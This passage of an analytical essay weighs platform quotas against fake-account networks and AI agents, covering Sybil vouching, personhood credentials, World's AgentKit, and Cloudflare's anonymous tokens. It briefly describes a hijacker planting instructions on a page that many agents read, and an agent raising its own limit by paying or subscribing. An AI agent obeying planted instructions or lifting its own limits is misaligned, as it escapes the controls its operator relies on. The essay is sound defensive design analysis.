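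Such networks already exist. The University of Cambridge mentions 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. Under today's limits, a network of that size could publish 285,000 posts and replies a day, and verifying its accounts at the average price would cost $114.

The newer networks may not want to publish that much. For the same NATO centre report, the company Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with more recent ones. The older accounts posted in large numbers and interacted mainly with each other. The newer ones write a few comments that fit the conversation under posts by journalists and influencers, who already have an audience. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drones in Polish airspace in September 2025 and classed 22% as fake, or about 800. If each wrote a single comment, none would exceed a quota, but readers would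 see hundreds of apparently independent opinions. Outsiders can't easily check the 22% figure, because Cyabra identifies fake accounts with a proprietary system.

An operator can also create apparent agreement by having its accounts rate each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another until it looks like a trusted business partner. This is Douceur's vouching problem, and it already affects registries of AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a system in which agents receive public feedback on blockchains, and flags 92.6% of the feedback on one blockchain, Base, as coming from Sybil accounts. The share was the same for feedback that claimed to include proof of payment, because the system doesn't check the proof. If a platform raised an account's quota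 because of such ratings, an operator with many accounts could increase Q as well as the number of accounts.

### Removing accounts or lowering quotas

In the cost formula, halving L has the same effect as halving Q. But a lower quota applies to everyone, including honest people who post a lot, whereas removal affects honest users only when the platform makes a mistake.

Removal also works against accounts that stay far below their quota, like those in the networks Cyabra describes. Suppose an account on X takes three actions a day and lasts 20 days. Each action then costs $0.10 ÷ 60, or about $0.0017, whether the quota Q is 2,400 or 250. If X removed the account after ten days, halving its lifetime L, the cost per action would double.

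But removing an account after 24 hours can't raise the cost of an action above $0.0004 if the account used its full quota on the first day. A lower quota for new accounts or a higher price per account would. X's half-hourly limits make faster removal worthwhile, because an account that X removes after an hour has used only part of its allowance.

Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced, either. VKontakte removed almost all the fake accounts in the test, but 70% of their engagement was still online, so the seller lost only the accounts and the buyer kept most of what they had paid for.

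Verifying replacements for the 42,000 accounts that X removed in July 2026 would cost their operators about $4,200 at the average price. At the price in Japan, it would cost more than $200,000, which is why proposals to make accounts scarce are attractive.

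## Quotas tied to a person, an organisation or a registered agent

Making accounts more expensive slows an operator down. A platform can also make extra accounts useless by counting actions per operator instead of per account, so that everything the operator runs shares one quota.

Suppose one person runs 50 agents on a social network, each with its own account, and the network allows 100 posts in any 24-hour period. The table compares a limit per account with a limit per person.

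| | Limit per account | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 agents, one day | 5,000 posts | 100 posts |
| All 50 agents, unattended for 60 hours | 15,000 posts | 300 posts |
| One faulty agent, unattended for 60 hours | 300 posts | 300 posts |
| Effect of a 51st agent | 100 more posts a day | none |

A per-person limit is no better against a single faulty agent, which at six posts a minute would use up the allowance it shares with the other 49 in 17 minutes. The network could prevent this with a second limit of, say, ten posts per agent. Counting by person helps most when many agents go wrong together. If a hijacker plants an instruction on a page that all 50 agents read, the agents can make 5,000 posts in a day under the per-account limit but only 100 under the per-person limit.

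To count this way, the network has to know that the 50 accounts belong to one person. The phone numbers that networks check today don't show this.

### One credential per person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a digital certificate that proves to a website that its holder is a real person and that the issuer has not given this person one before. A state, for example, might issue one to each person with a tax number. Cryptographers had worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s, but Adler and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Microsoft, thought the matter had become urgent because AI can now pass many of the tests websites use to recognise people.

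The process has four steps:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, which checks that they are real and have not enrolled before. The credential then sits on the person's phone.
2. When the person opens an account, the website asks for proof. The phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The website also receives a pseudonym that is valid only there. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym on this website and a different one on every other, so websites can't match their users, even with the issuer's help.
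4. If the person opens a second account, the same pseudonym arrives again. The website can refuse the account or add its posts to the existing count.

The website doesn't learn whether a person or an agent writes the posts, but it can enforce a quota without knowing. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also let their agents present the proof. A website could then recognise that several agents work for the same person without learning who that person is, and could suspend the person if the agents misbehave.

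A website may prefer to let each person have several accounts that it can't link to each other. It can then cap the number of accounts but can't add up their posts, so with three accounts the maximum in the example becomes 300 a day. The maximum also rises with the number of credential issuers. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody depends on one, and each issuer gives a person one credential. If the network accepts five issuers, one person can post up to 500 times a day, which is still a tenth of 5,000.

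### World's credentials for agents

World, an identity project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, has built a credential of this kind. To get it, people visit a device called the Orb, which photographs their eyes and face. According to World's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the images into an iris code, checks that the person has not verified before, sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copy.

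In March 2026 World added AgentKit, which lets a person lend this proof to an agent. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how Exa, a search service for AI agents, uses it. The person first registers the agent's digital wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain. When the agent asks for a search, Exa replies with a challenge, and the agent signs it with the wallet's key. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number for the person behind it. Exa runs the search if that person has free requests left this month.

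Exa gives each person 100 free search requests and 100 free page-fetching requests a month. Someone with 50 agents gets the same 200 as someone with one, because all their agents' wallets are linked to the same number. An agent that has used up the free requests can pay for more in stablecoins, so the quota limits how much Exa gives away but doesn't cap what an agent can do.

In June 2026, World tested a real cap by offering 500 hats, one per verified person, for agents to find and order from an online shop. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, buyers in four countries claimed them all, and using extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats. Few people would go to much trouble for a second promotional hat, so the test shows that the per-person count works but not that it withstands an attack. Enforcing a cap on concert tickets will be harder, since touts can resell them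 at a profit. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to reserve some of the tickets for its 2027 tour for verified people.

Adoption has almost stopped growing. World reported nearly 18 million verified people in March 2026 and more than 18 million in October, or roughly one person in 450 worldwide, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* reports that holders had presented their proofs more than 475 million times by July, an average of about 26 times each. AgentKit was still in beta in October, and none of the named partners for World's new banking product was a bank.

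World also offers a quicker check in which a phone camera confirms that somebody is present. It doesn't require an Orb, but it can't support a quota per person because it doesn't establish that each check is of a different person.

### Counting uses without knowing the user

For many requests, a website only needs to check that the sender has not used up a quota, which doesn't require even a pseudonym. Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare has used since 2019, makes this check possible with tokens that the website accepts only once. Each token is a random number with the issuer's signature on it. The user's software disguises the number before sending it for signing and removes the disguise afterwards, so the issuer can't recognise the token later.

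Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how such credentials could limit AI agents. A user logs in to an AI platform, and the platform lets that user's agent collect, for example, 100 tokens an hour. A website that receives a token learns only that some user of that platform still had one left. An issuer can stop trusting a platform that it thinks lets agents collect too many tokens.

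This design applies the quota to each account a user has with an AI platform. Somebody with two accounts on one platform gets 200 tokens an hour, and somebody with accounts on five platforms gets 500. The system therefore moves the problem of people opening several accounts from the website to the AI companies, which may be better placed to deal with it if each account costs $20 a month. An agent that runs on its owner's computer with a freely available model has no platform to vouch for it, so a website would have to count its requests another way.

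Cloudflare and others are developing two successors to these tokens:

- Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let a user derive many single-use tokens from one credential. The limit applies separately at each website, so a credential for 100 uses allows 2,000 requests spread over 20 websites.
- Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) hold a hidden balance. After each request, the website issues a new credential with the remaining credit, or refuses to issue one and so ends the user's access.

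With ACT, a website can deduct more credits for a suspicious request than for an ordinary one. If a user has 100 credits, and the website deducts one for an ordinary post and 20 for an identical message to a stranger, the user can write 100 ordinary posts or send five of those messages. This quota reflects the harm per action a little better than a plain count does, though the website still has to recognise the harmful request. ACT also doesn't allow two requests at once from the same credential, so 50 agents sharing one would have to take turns.

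ARC has the opposite weakness. Nobody can withdraw a credential after issuing it, so a hijacked agent can always use the rest of its allowance. Cloudflare proposes using ARC for a user's first visit and ACT afterwards.

Cloudflare's measurements suggest that computing time is no obstacle. Its server issues an ARC credential for 1,000 uses in 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 of the less compute-intensive single-use tokens. Checking an ARC use takes longer than checking a token, so the server's total for 1,000 requests is about 741 milliseconds with ARC and 156 with the tokens. Both are under a millisecond per request.

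A harder problem is that in both ARC and ACT the website needs the issuer's private key to check a credential. That works for Cloudflare, which can issue credentials for the websites it protects, but not when the issuer and the website belong to companies that don't share secrets. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), an outside summary of an April Cloudflare post, both schemes were still IETF drafts, while the older Privacy Pass handled billions of tokens a day. Cloudflare had not published any figures for ARC in ordinary use.

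Anonymity makes enforcement harder. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), one proposal for applying ARC to automated traffic, states that it can't support lists of banned users or audits of a bot's behaviour, since both require knowing who the bot is. A social network needs each user to have at least a lasting pseudonym, so that a suspended spammer can't come back the next day. Anonymous tokens are better suited to agents that read pages or make occasional requests.

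### Signed traffic and registered agents

Web Bot Auth, another proposal, lets an AI platform identify itself to websites so that impostors can't pass off their traffic as the platform's. It identifies the platform but not the individual user, and Cloudflare wants to keep it that way to protect users' privacy.

An AI platform is a poor unit for counting requests because many users share it. Suppose 1,000 users of a platform visit a website through their agents, each making five requests per day. If the website limits the platform to 5,000 requests per day, one abusive user can consume them all and shut out the other 999. If it allows 50,000, the abusive user can send that many. The draft on anonymous bot authentication gives the same argument for limits on individual agents.

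Giving each agent an identifier doesn't by itself stop someone from getting around a quota, because software can register another agent as easily as another account. The identifier has to be tied to something scarce. On Moltbook, applying the post limit to each owner instead of each agent would have cut the daily maximum from 72 million posts to 816,000. The identifier also has to be hard to steal. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) notes that the site's open database exposed its agents' access tokens, which an attacker could use to edit or delete the agents' posts or feed the agents instructions. An attacker could also have used the tokens to post under any quota the agents had.

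Common standards are a long way off. The IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026) aims at a consistent way to check whether an agent is legitimate and acts within its authority, but it is a six-month draft that was due to expire on 3 October.

### Organisations

Because companies cannot be identified by an iris scan, a platform that sets a quota for an organisation has to identify it by a paid contract, a domain name or an entry in a company register. The platform then adds up the use of all the organisation's mailboxes or projects, so a new mailbox brings little or no extra quota, as under Microsoft's formula for outgoing mail.

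However, an operator can found another organisation, and in many countries that costs less than recruiting another person. Microsoft therefore keeps new organisations on a fraction of the quota for two months. A platform could also tie quotas to both organisations and people, letting each employee with a personhood credential vouch for some of the firm's agents. In the example, a firm with ten such employees and 50 agents could then publish 1,000 posts a day. World's partner Okta, which manages logins for companies, plans something similar, using World ID to connect agents to verified people.

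### Objections and replies

A quota per person can restrict honest operators who run many agents. X's developer guidelines permit separate alert accounts for separate cities, such as one for New York's weather and one for Los Angeles's. Under a limit of 100 posts a day per person, somebody who ran 50 of these accounts could publish only two posts a day for each city, too few during a storm. The platform can sell such operators more posts, but then spammers can buy them too. It can approve operators individually, which takes staff. Or it can count only posts that reach people who did not ask for them, which would exempt a weather service's posts to its subscribers.

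In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World Foundation engineer argues that payment alone is a poor way to ration scarce goods, because agents that can pay can also buy up all the tickets. World stands to benefit from this argument, but the gap in Exa's quota illustrates it.

A personhood credential should reveal less personal information than the photo of a passport that some websites now request, but users still have to trust the issuer when they enrol. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* objects that users have to take the company's word that it deletes or protects their biometric data. Adler and colleagues recommend that issuers store as little data as possible and submit to audits, and they don't require biometrics.

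AgentKit also seems to fall short of their standard because AgentBook links each of a person's wallets to the same anonymous number, so two websites that look up the same agent could probably tell that they have the same customer. World's system is designed to prevent such links between ordinary verifications, which use a new code each time.

**Exclusion.** Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. They propose requiring the credential only for extras, not for the basic service. This leaves the quota for unverified accounts open to abuse. If each unverified account may post ten times a day, an operator can make 5,000 posts a day with 500 accounts, which cost about $50 at ten cents each. Lowering the quota to one post raises the cost of the same volume to $500, but also limits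 people without documents to one post a day.

**Sale and rental.** In 2023 buyers in China paid as little as $30 for World IDs from people in Cambodia, Kenya and other countries, according to a report cited by Gizmodo. World confirmed to The Block that some people had accepted rewards to sign up for an ID that went to somebody else's app, and it changed the sign-up procedure. The original owner can reclaim the ID with a second scan, so a buyer can't know how long it will work. The problem has persisted, and the blockchain investigator ZachXBT still cited the black market in his criticism of World, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

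At $30 each, the 49 additional credentials needed to restore the 5,000 posts in the example cost $1,470, compared with about $5 for 50 accounts. The higher cost stops bulk spam for a while. At the invented value of one cent a post, a credential that allows 100 posts a day pays for itself in 30 days. A swindler whose tailored messages earn $2 each recovers the $30 after 15 posts.

Adler and colleagues expect people to rent out credentials that have no usage limit, and recommend that issuers re-check holders regularly. World's tool for Zoom calls does this with a live selfie at each meeting, but an agent that works overnight can't supply a selfie. AgentKit requires only a single registration, so a person could register a stranger's agent for a fee without handing over their phone or credential. The stranger's agent would at least have to share that person's quota.

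**Power of the issuer.** An issuer can create credentials for people who don't exist, each with a full quota. It can also decide which websites to serve, and a regulator may order it to stop. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy authority ordered World's developer to halt its data processing there, and World announced an appeal, as Biometric Update reported. Brazil has banned offering cryptocurrency for biometric data. According to sysdesign-wiki, Cloudflare's April post requires that anonymous credentials on the open web have no single gatekeeper. Having several issuers would meet that condition, but each additional issuer raises the number of posts one person can make.

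### Relying on another company's quota

Whatever a quota is tied to, an operator who relies on it is relying on a limit that another company can change. X cut its limits without an announcement, and Microsoft cancelled a limit it had planned. Raising a limit is a greater safety risk than lowering it, and an operator is less likely to notice because nothing stops working.

An agent may be able to raise its own limit. X gives paying subscribers a higher quota, so an agent with a browser and a card could get one by subscribing. Exa's documentation gives paying for more as the next step for users who reach the limit. An operator who wants the quota to hold has to make sure the agent cannot pay.

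These quotas are difficult to test from outside. X lists exceeding its rate limits among the abuses for which it suspends apps, so a developer who does so deliberately as a test risks suspension. X's guidelines also require developers to keep non-public information confidential, and they count API rate limits as non-public. X may audit a developer once a year, but the guidelines don't mention a right for developers to audit X. Exa doesn't show its free-request counter to the agent, so the agent learns it has reached the limit only when Exa asks for payment.

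For now, an operator can assume that a published quota probably holds today, for this account and this plan. It is prudent to set a smaller budget for the agent and to ask whether the harm would still be tolerable if the platform raised its limit tenfold overnight. To count as a safeguard in its own right, a quota would need a published commitment with at least these parts:

| The platform commits to | Otherwise |
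|---|---|
| the number, the unit, the type of window and the counting key | the operator can't calculate a maximum |
| a list of exempt actions, plans and customers | the agent may act outside the count |
| notice before any increase, and the option of keeping the old limit | the maximum can rise unnoticed |
| no increase by payment or request without a person's approval | a hijacked agent can raise its own limit |
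| a stated margin of error, checked by outsiders | nobody knows whether the limit holds under load |
| a readable counter, and alerts to an address the agent doesn't handle | the operator learns of trouble too late |
| disclosure of failures, and compensation for them | the company loses nothing by breaking its promise |

Google's and Microsoft's pages on mail limits largely meet the first requirement and part of the second. The spending limit in the planned EU payment rules, with its four-hour wait before an increase, goes further on the third and fourth. That limit would be legally binding, whereas a mail provider or social network can withdraw a voluntary commitment as easily as it can change a quota, unless the commitment is in the operator's contract.
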